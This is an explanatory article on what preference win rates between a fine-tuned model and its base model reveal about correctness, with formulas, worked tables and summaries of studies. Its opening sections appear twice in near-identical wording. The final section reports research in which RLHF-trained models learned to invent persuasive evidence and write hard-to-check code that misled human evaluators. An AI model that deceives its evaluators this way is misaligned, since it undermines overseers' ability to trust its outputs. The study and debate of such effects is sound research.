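# Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model by preference: what a win rate shows about truth

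## What a win rate measures and how it relates to correctness

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one language model's answer to another's. Developers often report one after fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. They put the same questions to the original model and the fine-tuned one, show both answers to a judge, and count how often the fine-tuned model wins. The judge may be a person or another language model. Win rates are popular because they are inexpensive to collect and work on open-ended requests that have no answer key.

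It is also easy to read too much into a win rate. A developer who announces a 61% win rate has reported how often a judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answers. Many readers will take this to mean that the model is now right more often, which is a different claim. An answer is correct if it matches an answer key, passes a test or agrees with checked evidence, and somebody has to establish that independently of the judge's preference.

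### Base models and fine-tunes

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. This makes the model fluent but does not ensure that its responses are the ones people want to see, as Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy*. Given a question, a pretrained model may answer it or may continue with more questions, since many documents contain lists of questions.

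Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next in most pipelines. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to make those answers more probable. The model learns the style of the examples as well as their content.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) both train on comparisons between answers. In RLHF, people choose between pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model (the reward model) to predict their choices. The language model then learns by trial and error to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying far from its starting point. DPO skips the reward model and trains directly on stored pairs, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods optimize for the kind of judgment that a win rate counts, so a higher win rate is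 expected after training. However, Zhang and Ranganath show that a model can improve on DPO's own objective while its win rate falls.

The base model is the model before a round of fine-tuning, and the fine-tune is the model after it. The literature uses "base model" in two ways. Sometimes it means the raw pretrained model, as when Zhang and Ranganath begin with Pythia-2.8b, a small open pretrained model. Sometimes it means whatever model the developer started from, which has often already had instruction training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the term for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) refers to "the underlying SFT base model". In *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?*, Jansen (2026) compares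 fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with "non-fine-tuned base models" on 100 decision questions, where "non-fine-tuned" means that the models had not yet had Jansen's own training.

The meaning of a win rate depends on whether the base model is a raw pretrained model or an instruction-trained one. A fine-tune that beats a raw pretrained model may have learned little more than to answer the question instead of rambling. An instruction-trained model already answers questions, so a fine-tune needs some other advantage to beat it, but that advantage can still be style.

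"Baseline" is a third confusing term. It means whichever model the evaluated model is compared against. AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark of 805 instructions, compares every model with the same baseline, which was GPT-4 Turbo when *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) described it. An AlpacaEval score therefore doesn't compare a fine-tuned model with its base model unless the developer uses the base model as the baseline.

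### From one question to a percentage

Suppose both models are asked at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. The base model correctly answers "About 70 °C". The fine-tuned model answers 80 °C, in three tidy paragraphs that explain air pressure and give some advice about cooking pasta at altitude. The evaluator removes the models' names, labels the answers A and B in random order, and gives both to the judge. A careful evaluator also does an order swap, having each pair judged again with the positions reversed, in case the judge tends to prefer whichever answer comes first. A judge who does not know the boiling point and does not look it up will quite likely choose the three paragraphs, which counts as a win for the fine-tuned model.

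Evaluators differ in the verdicts they allow. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote, has recorded four: model A, model B, a tie, and a tie because both answers were bad, as *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes. AlpacaEval takes from its judge a probability of preferring the evaluated model. The usual way to turn discrete verdicts into a percentage counts a tie as half a win, and *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) gives the standard formula. With *w* wins and *t* ties in *N* comparisons,

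W = (w + 0.5t) / N

If each tie counts as half a win, 55 wins, 12 ties and 33 losses in 100 comparisons give a win rate of 61%. The win rate is 62.5% (55 out of 88) if the evaluator discards ties, and 55% if only outright wins count. A win rate published without its tie rule is therefore ambiguous, in this example by up to 7.5 percentage points. Counting ties as half-wins also treats a tie between two excellent responses the same as a tie between two bad ones.

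When ties count as half a win, the win rate W has three properties that Dubois and colleagues list for AlpacaEval. It ranges from 0% to 100%, swapping the two models turns W into 100% − W, and a model compared with itself scores 50%. That makes 50% the natural mark for "no difference", but only in whatever the judge was responding to.

### What goes into a preference

A judge may like an answer because it is on topic, clear, complete, pleasant in tone or right. The evaluator writes down one letter.

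In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave annotators instructions for weighing correctness against other qualities when comparing answers for an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 samples. Overall helpfulness comes first and drives the ranking. Correctness and completeness come second, as a single item that prioritizes instruction following and factual accuracy. Clarity, including readable formatting, comes third. Length and complexity should decide only when everything else is equal. The instructions are careful, and annotators could check facts with a search engine, but factual accuracy is still only part of the second item.

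The annotators also wrote a sentence or two justifying each choice. Wang and colleagues searched these justifications for keywords and found correctness words in 49.4% of them, coherence words in 49.5% and words about length or detail in 31.2%. On science and engineering questions, the correctness figure was higher, as one would hope, at 62.4%. These correctness figures are rough. The search overcounts because its list includes "complete" and "informative", which have little to do with truth, and it undercounts because it misses annotators who made the point in other words.

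Those were paid annotators with a rulebook. For ordinary users, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had GPT-4o infer the reasons behind 18,319 Chatbot Arena votes. It gave two reasons for most votes. Clarity came up in 48% of all votes, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29%, conciseness and relevance in 15% each, and engagement in 11%. I would not rely on the exact percentages because the reasons are a language model's guesses, although 50 recruited raters who saw such pairs of responses next to a list of candidate reasons picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time.

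## What a win rate measures and how it relates to correctness

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, either a person or a language model, prefers one language model's answers to another's. Developers often report one after fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. They give the same questions to the original model and the fine-tuned one, show both answers to the judge, and count how often the fine-tuned model wins. Win rates are popular because they are cheap to collect and work on open-ended requests, which have no answer key.

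A 61% win rate measures how often a judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the base model's. Many readers will take it to mean that the fine-tuned model is right more often, which is a different claim. To establish that, someone has to check the answers against an answer key, a test or verified evidence, regardless of which ones the judge preferred.

### Base models and fine-tunes

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. This makes the model fluent but, as Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy*, does not ensure that its responses are the ones people want to see. A pretrained model given a question may answer it or may continue with more questions, since many documents contain lists of questions.

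Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to make those answers more probable. The model learns the style of the examples as well as their content.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) both train on comparisons. In RLHF, people choose between pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model (the reward model) to predict their choices. The language model then learns by trial and error to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. DPO skips the reward model and trains directly on stored pairs, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods train the model toward the kind of judgment that a win rate later counts, so training should raise the win rate,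 though this is not guaranteed. Zhang and Ranganath show that a model can improve on DPO's own objective while its win rate falls.

The base model is the model that goes into a round of fine-tuning, and the fine-tune is the model that comes out. "Base model" has two meanings in the literature. It can mean a raw pretrained model, such as Pythia-2.8b, the small open model that Zhang and Ranganath start from. It can also mean whatever model the developer started from, which has often had instruction training already. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the term for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) refers to "the underlying SFT base model", where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. In *What If Chain-of-Thought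 Is Not Enough?*, Jansen (2026) compares fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with "non-fine-tuned base models" on 100 decision questions, where "non-fine-tuned" means that Jansen had not yet trained them.

What a win rate shows depends on whether the base model is a raw pretrained model or an instruction-trained one. A fine-tuned model that beats a raw pretrained model may have learned little more than to answer the question without rambling. An instruction-trained model already answers questions, so beating it requires some other difference that raters prefer, which can still be style.

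In a win rate, the baseline is whichever model the evaluated model is compared against, which may not be its base model. AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark of 805 instructions, compares every model with one fixed baseline, which was GPT-4 Turbo when *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) described the benchmark. A fine-tuned model's AlpacaEval score therefore doesn't compare it with its base model unless the developer has made the base model the baseline.

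### From one question to a percentage

Suppose a base model and its fine-tune are asked at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. The base model correctly answers "About 70 °C". The fine-tune writes three tidy paragraphs, with an explanation of air pressure and advice about cooking pasta at altitude, but wrongly gives the temperature as 80 °C. The evaluator removes the models' names, labels the answers A and B in random order, and asks the judge to choose one. A careful evaluator also does an order swap, showing the judge each pair again with the positions reversed, in case the judge favours whichever answer comes first. A judge who does not know the boiling point and does not look it up will quite likely choose the three paragraphs, which counts as a win for the fine-tune.

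Evaluators differ in the verdicts they allow. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote, has recorded four: model A, model B, a tie, and a tie because both answers were bad, as *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes. AlpacaEval takes from its judge a probability of preferring the evaluated model. The usual way to turn discrete verdicts into a percentage counts a tie as half a win, and *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) gives the formula. With *w* wins and *t* ties in *N* comparisons,

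W = (w + 0.5t) / N

If a tie counts as half a win, 55 wins, 12 ties and 33 losses in 100 comparisons give a win rate of 61%. Excluding ties gives 55 out of 88, or 62.5%, and counting only outright wins gives 55%. The choice of tie rule changes the result by up to 7.5 percentage points in this example, so a published win rate is ambiguous unless the rule is stated. The half-win rule also treats a tie between two excellent responses the same as a tie between two bad ones.

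When a tie counts as half a win, the win rate W has some convenient properties, which Dubois and colleagues list for AlpacaEval. It ranges from 0% to 100%, and swapping the two models turns W into 100% − W. A model compared with itself scores 50%, so 50% is the natural mark for "no difference", though the kind of difference being measured depends on what influenced the judge.

### What goes into a preference

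A judge may like an answer because it is on topic, clear, complete, pleasant in tone or right. The evaluator writes down one letter.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, told annotators how to weigh different qualities when comparing answers for an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 samples. Overall helpfulness came first and drove the ranking. Correctness and completeness came second, as a single item that prioritized instruction following and factual accuracy. Clarity, including readable formatting, came third. Length and complexity were to decide only when everything else was equal. The instructions were careful, and annotators could use a search engine to check facts, but factual accuracy was still only part of the second item.

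The annotators also wrote a sentence or two justifying each choice. Wang and colleagues searched these justifications for keywords and found words about correctness in 49.4% of them, coherence in 49.5%, and length or detail in 31.2%. The correctness figure is rough, because the keywords include "complete" and "informative", which have little to do with truth, and because the search misses annotators who described correctness in other words. It rose to 62.4% on science and engineering questions, as one would hope.

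Those annotators were paid and followed a rulebook. To study ordinary users, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had GPT-4o infer the reasons behind 18,319 Chatbot Arena votes, usually two per vote. It listed clarity for 48% of votes, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29%, conciseness and relevance for 15% each, and engagement for 11%. These are a language model's guesses, although 50 recruited raters who saw pairs of responses like these with a list of candidate reasons picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but clarity probably does influence votes much more often than accuracy.

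Tone can also affect which answer is preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), had three language models grade answers from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, another preference dataset. All three rated the preferred answers as more agreeable than the rejected ones in every dataset. Their agreement with one another on individual answers was only fair to moderate, so the direction of the finding is more certain than its size.

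A confound is a difference between the answers, such as length, that can change which one is preferred without any change in correctness. Language-model judges add two more. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants, and preference leakage is a bias towards a model trained on text written by the judge or a related model. Evaluators can try to adjust for a confound statistically. For example, the length-controlled win rate of Dubois and colleagues estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long, but it doesn't adjust for other confounds. Some of these influences on preference may be reasonable. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) found that presentation was associated with votes in a French government arena. They note that arena rankings "do not directly measure factual accuracy", but add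 that a longer answer may also be more complete.

Models can have similar preference scores but differ on tests of correctness. *VibeCheck* (2024) notes that Chatbot Arena visitors preferred Llama-3-70b about as often as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, though both of those models did better on benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Nobody could have inferred those benchmark results from the votes alone. The difference in scores does not prove that visitors voted for wrong answers, because they were not asking exam questions.

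### The best possible summary of the votes

Zhang and Ranganath prove that, in a precise sense, no other summary of the same votes can do better than the win rate. They describe preference data by how often each question comes up, how often each model gives each answer, and how likely the judge is to prefer one answer to the other. The evaluator picks the questions and the models. The preference probabilities come from the setting in which the evaluator collects the votes, which includes the particular judges and their instructions.

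They require any score to be preference-consistent and prevalence-consistent. A score is preference-consistent if, given one question and one fixed answer each from the model and its opponent, it goes up whenever the judge becomes more likely to prefer the model's answer. Prevalence consistency means that if a model gives one kind of answer 30% of the time and another kind 70% of the time, its score is 0.3 times the score for the first kind plus 0.7 times the score for the second. The same rule must hold for mixtures of questions and of the opponent's answers.

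The result follows quickly. Any model is a mixture of single answers and any test set is a mixture of single questions, so prevalence-consistency breaks the score down into a weighted average over cases that each consist of one question and two answers. Preference-consistency then makes the value of each case an increasing function of the judge's preference probability *p*. The score has to be

score = average of T(p)

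where the average runs over questions and answers in proportion to how often they occur, and T is some strictly increasing function. If T leaves *p* as it is, this is the ordinary win rate.

The theorem refers to "a form of" win rate because T can be chosen freely, and two permitted choices can rank the same models differently. Suppose the judge prefers model A to a common opponent with probability 0.60 on every question, and prefers model B to that opponent with probability 0.95 on half the questions and 0.20 on the rest. The ordinary win rate puts A ahead, 60% to 57.5%. If T is the log-odds, which gives extra weight to near-certain wins, B leads with an average of 0.78 to A's 0.41.

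Zhang and Ranganath's theorem says that win rate is the only evaluation that can matter "based on preference data alone", but such data does not determine which model is more accurate. The same votes are compatible with two opposite answer keys, one on which the fine-tuned model is right wherever the models differ, and one on which the base model is. Switching keys reverses the accuracy comparison but leaves every vote, and therefore every score the theorem allows, unchanged. The judges might have voted differently if the facts had been different, but that is an assumption about the judges, and the votes alone cannot establish it. Accuracy also fails the theorem's first requirement as soon as a judge prefers a polished error to a plain correct answer, because the score would then have to rank the error higher.

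The experiments in the same paper are an example of this circularity. Zhang and Ranganath trained a judge model for each dataset, relabelled the training preferences with it, and then used the same judge to compute win rates, without using an answer key. This is sensible for their purpose, which was to compare training methods.

They also derive a formula for the win rate a developer should expect after sampling pairs of answers from a model, having a judge choose between them, and fine-tuning the model on the chosen answers. Each of the starting model's answers has some probability of beating another randomly drawn answer from that model to the same question. If the training fully succeeds, the win rate over the starting model is 0.5 plus twice the variance of this probability across answers to the same question, averaged over questions. Suppose a model writes long answers half the time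 and short ones half the time, with equal accuracy, and the judge always picks the longer answer, choosing at random when the lengths are equal. A long answer then beats a random rival with probability 0.75 and a short one with probability 0.25. The variance is 0.0625, so the fine-tuned model should win 62.5% of comparisons, even though it has only learned to give long answers three-quarters of the time and is no more accurate than before.

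### The missing link between votes and accuracy

Inferring accuracy from votes requires specifying how the judge votes when the two answers differ in correctness and when they don't. An answer key sorts the questions into four groups: both models right, both wrong, only the fine-tune right, and only the base model right. A pair of answers is discordant if exactly one is correct, and concordant if both are correct or both are wrong.

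Let *b* be the share of questions that only the fine-tune gets right and *c* the share that only the base model gets right. Questions that both get right add equally to both accuracies, so the accuracy gain is b − c. The remaining share, 1 − b − c, is concordant. Now let the judge pick the fine-tune with probability *s* on concordant pairs, *h* when only the fine-tune is right, and *f* when only the base model is right, with a tie as half a pick. Multiplying each share by its probability and adding up gives

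W = s(1 − b − c) + hb + fc

A perfect judge always picks the correct answer when only one is correct (h = 1, f = 0) and splits concordant pairs evenly (s = 0.5). The formula then shrinks to

W = 0.5 + (b − c)/2

and a 61% win rate would mean a 22-point gain in accuracy. Something like this reading is in the back of many people's minds when they see a win rate. It has a consequence that can be checked. The gain b − c cannot exceed b + c, so a perfect judge can only report 61% if the two models differ in correctness on at least 22% of the questions. A light fine-tune that mostly changed the tone may not come near that.

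The even split is the main concern, because *s* can differ from 0.5 even when judges make no mistakes. *The Weakest Link* (2026) uses a pairwise judge only on mathematics solutions that have both reached the correct answer, and asks it to compare their clarity, rigour and completeness. Every pair is concordant by design, and the comparison is meant to detect an uneven *s*. The guidelines of Wang and colleagues likewise tell annotators to call one of two correct answers "better" if it is significantly clearer or better formatted. Judges who follow such instructions well will produce an *s* far from 0.5 whenever a fine-tune writes more clearly than its base model.

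In an example with 1,000 questions, the judge likes the fine-tuned model's style and notices the base model's errors more readily than the fine-tuned model's.

| Outcome | Questions | Chance the judge picks the fine-tune | Wins for the fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 500 | 0.70 | 350 |
| Both wrong | 300 | 0.70 | 210 |
| Only the fine-tune right | 80 | 0.85 | 68 |
| Only the base model right | 120 | 0.45 | 54 |
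| Total | 1,000 | | 682 |

The fine-tune wins 68.2% of the comparisons, but its accuracy is 58%, down from the base model's 62%. Applying the perfect-judge formula to the win rate would give an accuracy gain of 36 points, even though the models differ in correctness on only 20% of the questions. In 264 of its 682 wins, the fine-tune's answer is wrong. The base model is also wrong in 210 of these and right in the other 54.

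The judge in this example picks the correct answer more often than not, 85% of the time when only the fine-tune is right and 55% of the time when only the base model is. The distortion in the win rate comes mainly from the 800 concordant pairs, as one can see by changing only *s*.

| *s* | Win rate | Accuracy change a perfect-judge reading would give | True accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 44.2% | −11.6 points | −4 points |
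| 0.50 | 52.2% | +4.4 points | −4 points |
| 0.60 | 60.2% | +20.4 points | −4 points |
| 0.70 | 68.2% | +36.4 points | −4 points |
| 0.80 | 76.2% | +52.4 points | −4 points |

Each change of 0.1 in *s* moves the win rate by 8 points. If the judge instead always prefers the right answer on discordant pairs (h = 1, f = 0) while *s* stays at 0.70, the win rate drops only to 64%, and the less accurate model still wins comfortably.

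In the row for s = 0.50, the judge has no stylistic lean on concordant pairs, but the win rate is still above one half because the judge picks a wrong answer over a correct one more often when the wrong answer is the fine-tune's (*f* = 0.45) than when it is the base model's (1 − *h* = 0.15). If *f* were also 0.15, the win rate would be 48.6%, correctly below one half.

An experiment by Dubois and colleagues illustrates how large *s* can get. They compared a single GPT-4 model with itself under different prompts. It won 22.9% of comparisons when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. The correctness of its answers may have shifted a little, but the model's knowledge was the same throughout.

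### When a win rate does imply a gain

Rearranging the formula shows where the bar stands. As long as the judge is more likely to pick the fine-tune when the fine-tune alone is right than when the base model alone is (h > f), accuracy has risen exactly when

W > s(1 − b − c) + (b + c)(h + f)/2

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.56 + 0.13, or 69%. The observed win rate of 68.2% looks strong but is just below break-even.

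The two models are equally accurate at a win rate of 50% if the judge splits concordant pairs evenly and errs equally often in both directions on discordant ones (s = 0.5 and h + f = 1). The gain in accuracy is then (2W − 1)/(h − f). If the judge picks the correct answer in 80% of discordant pairs, a win rate of 61% implies a gain of about 37 percentage points, compared with 22 for a perfect judge. Errors that are equally common in both directions therefore make the win rate understate the change in accuracy, but they don't reverse its direction.

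If an evaluator assumes only that the judge picks the base model at least half the time when the base model alone is right, and accuracy has not risen, the fine-tuned model's win rate can be at most *s*(1 − *b* − *c*) + 0.75(*b* + *c*). With the example's *s* of 0.70 and 20% discordant pairs, that limit is 71%, and a higher win rate implies that accuracy rose. If *s* were 0.80, the limit would be 79%. Without any assumption about the judge, no win rate shows whether accuracy has risen, because a judge who always picks the fine-tuned model gives it a 100% win rate regardless of which answers are correct. A low win rate doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy either. In the example, the base model wins only 31.8% of comparisons but is 4 points more accurate than the fine-tuned model.

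All these conditions are awkward to apply. An evaluator who wants to know *s* needs an answer key to sort the pairs into concordant and discordant, and anyone who has applied the key to every question has already counted *b* and *c* and no longer needs W. The formula is useful when the key covers only a sample of the questions. The rates *h* and 1 − *f* correspond to sensitivity and specificity, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such rates to calibrate a judge's results. In one experiment there, the ground truth is the human preference label, so this kind of correction recovers what people would have preferred but leaves the question of accuracy open.

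### Answers that make many claims

A long answer usually contains both true and false claims, so whether it counts as right, and where the pair goes in the table of outcomes, depends on the scoring rule. Suppose that, asked about the causes of a war, the base model makes 10 claims, of which 9 are true, and the fine-tune makes 30, of which 24 are true. The fine-tune's answer has more true claims and more false ones, and its share of true claims is lower, at 80% compared with 90%. If one false claim makes an answer wrong, both answers are wrong and the pair is concordant. If 85% of an answer's claims must be true, only the base model is right. If an answer needs 20 true claims to cover the subject, only the fine-tune is right.

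Judges have no fixed rule either. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits the quality that a judge perceives into desirability, which does not depend on length and includes trustworthiness, and information mass, which grows with length. Information mass measures entropy, roughly how much unpredictable content the text holds, so a false claim can add to it as well as a true one. By contrast, on the rating scale that Wang and colleagues' annotators used, an answer that leaves a little out but contains nothing misleading can get 4 out of 5 for correctness and completeness, while one that mixes correct and incorrect information gets 3.

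Counting claims also ignores which of them the user asked about. The same guidelines include an example with two answers to the question "Who won the Euro 2024 football tournament?" One answer has Spain winning on 13 July in Munich, and the other has England winning on 14 July in Berlin. Spain won on 14 July in Berlin. The first answer gets one claim in three right and the second gets two, but under the guidelines, annotators should prefer the first.

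## Studies that measured both preference and correctness

Several research groups have fine-tuned a model and measured both how much judges liked its answers and how often the answers were right. Preference rose in most of these experiments, but accuracy rose in some, stayed flat in others and sometimes fell.

Very few of the experiments directly test how well a win rate tracks correctness. Such a test would have a fine-tuned model and its own base model answer the same questions, with preference and correctness judged independently. Researchers often compared the fine-tuned model with some third model, asked evaluators whether a single answer was right, or measured preference and accuracy on different questions. Most of the models date from 2022 to 2024, so the effect sizes are out of date. The reasons why preference and correctness agreed or disagreed are more likely to hold for newer models.

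### Preference up, accuracy flat or down

In 2023, developers of small open models were fine-tuning them on ChatGPT's answers, and several announced that they had nearly caught up with it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned base models (GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens, or word pieces, of ChatGPT output, much of it from conversations that users had posted online. Then 71 crowd workers compared these models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Three workers rated each pair of answers, and the majority decided. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

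The imitation models did no better than their base models on MMLU or HumanEval (a set of programming problems), and they did worse on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions answerable from Wikipedia. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions fell from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

Gudibande and colleagues compared the fine-tunes' accuracy with that of their base models, but their workers compared the fine-tunes with ChatGPT, so the study has no win rate against LLaMA itself. They noticed that the base models often failed to follow instructions while the fine-tunes stayed on task, so the fine-tunes would probably have won such a comparison easily. The 70% also differs from a standard win rate because it counts every tie in the imitation model's favour. The ratings directly show that workers saw little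 difference in quality between ChatGPT and models with much less factual knowledge. This finding is limited, though, because the 255 prompts were general requests, not Natural Questions items, and the researchers had removed coding prompts, since crowd workers could not check them reliably.

Style probably explains the high ratings. GPT-4 classified 57% of the base LLaMA model's answers as authoritative in tone, compared with 98% for both ChatGPT and the model with the most imitation training. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, and that imitation model did so 81% of the time. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explain how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, using an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. The imitation model's answer is wrong throughout, while ChatGPT's is mostly correct.

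Crowd workers' ratings did, however, reflect quality to some extent. They levelled off as the researchers added imitation data but rose with a larger base model, which also improved accuracy. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern.

Gudibande and colleagues also ran a narrower experiment, training on 6,000 short factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT. This raised the Natural Questions score from 17 to 22 for the smaller LLaMA model and from 20 to 27 for the larger. Answer format may explain some of the difference between broad and narrow training. The test requires an exact match with the reference answer, which lowers the scores of models that have learned to answer in conversational paragraphs, and the answers in the narrow training data were only a few words long. The lack of any gain on three quite different benchmarks is therefore firmer evidence than the drop on Natural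 Questions.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared a fine-tuned model with the model it started from, which is closer to what a published win rate usually describes. They first trained Llama-2 70B on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. They then applied DPO, using that supervised model to score its own sampled answers for how well they followed the instruction. On the AlpacaEval instructions, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the DPO model's answers to the supervised model's 72.9% of the time.

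Lin and colleagues measured accuracy with FActScore, which splits an answer into small factual claims and gives the percentage that a reference source supports. They applied it to biographies of 183 people, answers to 241 AlpacaEval instructions that call for facts, and answers to 141 knowledge questions from the FAVA collection. Every model in the table is built on Llama-2 70B, and each win rate is against the standard DPO model.

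| Model | Win rate against standard DPO | FActScore, biographies | FActScore, AlpacaEval facts | FActScore, FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 27.1% | 44.7 | 38.6 | 54.4 |
| Standard DPO | 50.0% | 42.3 | 41.6 | 52.9 |
| DPO on factuality pairs only | 40.8% | 47.1 | 48.2 | 57.9 |
| DPO on both kinds of pair | 51.7% | 44.9 | 45.0 | 56.4 |
| Full FLAME method | 51.2% | 47.9 | 48.7 | 58.9 |
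| Llama-2-Chat (Meta's own fine-tune) | 66.2% | 33.2 | 39.3 | 47.5 |

Standard DPO lowered the score by 2.4 points on biographies and 1.5 points on FAVA, and raised it by 3 points on the AlpacaEval questions. A perfect judge would have reported a 72.9% win rate only if accuracy had risen by about 46 points. Only for the AlpacaEval questions do preference and accuracy come from the same source, and there the two at least moved in the same direction.

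The DPO model mainly wrote more, with AlpacaEval answers 64% longer than the supervised model's. Its biographies averaged 3.5 more correct claims (24.6 versus 21.1) and 8.2 more false ones (35.0 versus 26.8). Llama-2-Chat had the highest win rate in the table but the least accurate biographies, which averaged 43.6 false claims each.

Accuracy can fall with a warmer tone as well as with longer answers. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports this effect of tone. The instructions for making the training answers warmer called for empathy, reassurance and an informal style, but also for keeping every factual detail and adding little length. If the rewriting followed those instructions, the loss of reliability came from training on a friendlier manner, not from false statements in the training text. Checking the facts in the training data may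 therefore not prevent a loss of accuracy.

### A disputed case

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after RLHF and asked people whether each answer was correct. It measured approval of single answers rather than a win rate, and approval meant that the evaluator believed the answer was right.

One task used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers to a question about the passage and argue for its choice. The other used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. The starting models were Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B after supervised fine-tuning on these tasks.

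Wen and colleagues trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one fitted to human verdicts on QuALITY arguments and the other to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests of their own.

For each task, evaluators judged answers to 250 questions. The 35 readers could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. The 10 programmers, all students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes per answer and could run the code. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know which model had produced an answer.

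| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the settings. If we treat it as constant, we can work out from the first two columns of figures which answers gained approval. In programming, approval and the error rate both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all of the newly approved programs were wrong. In reading with the task-specific reward, the share of answers that were wrong but approved rose by about 11 points, and the share that were right and approved fell by about 5 points.

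The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, which are concordant pairs. If the evaluators had voted between the two answers, choosing the one they approved and calling a tie when they approved both or neither, the RLHF model would have won 62% of these reading comparisons under either reward and 59% of the programming ones.

Evaluators' comments and the answers suggest how this happened. After RLHF, the reading model invented more plausible evidence for wrong answers and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators found this code hard to read, so they relied on running a few tests, which it often passed. In one pair of wrong programs, evaluators caught the error in the program from the model before RLHF, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, but missed the errors in the program from the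 model after RLHF, which passed only 26.8%.

The dispute is about whether ordinary RLHF would have produced these models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found problems in the experiment's code while trying to build on it. The training program cut each story off after 482 tokens. When they gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories, it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. Its judgments are probably reliable enough for this purpose, because it answered 92–95% of the questions correctly when given the full story. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without any of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

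A model that cannot find the answer and earns its reward by sounding convincing has little to learn except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the original settings, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose during training from 49% to 72%. (The training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%, but the direction is the same.)

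Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators also lack time and information, and that human judges in an earlier experiment had also worked without the full story. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other information. They also objected that the original paper never mentions these choices. That is not entirely fair, because a table in its appendix lists the inputs to the task-specific reward model, and the story is not among them. However, the paper does not discuss the effect of omitting the story or mention the cuts.

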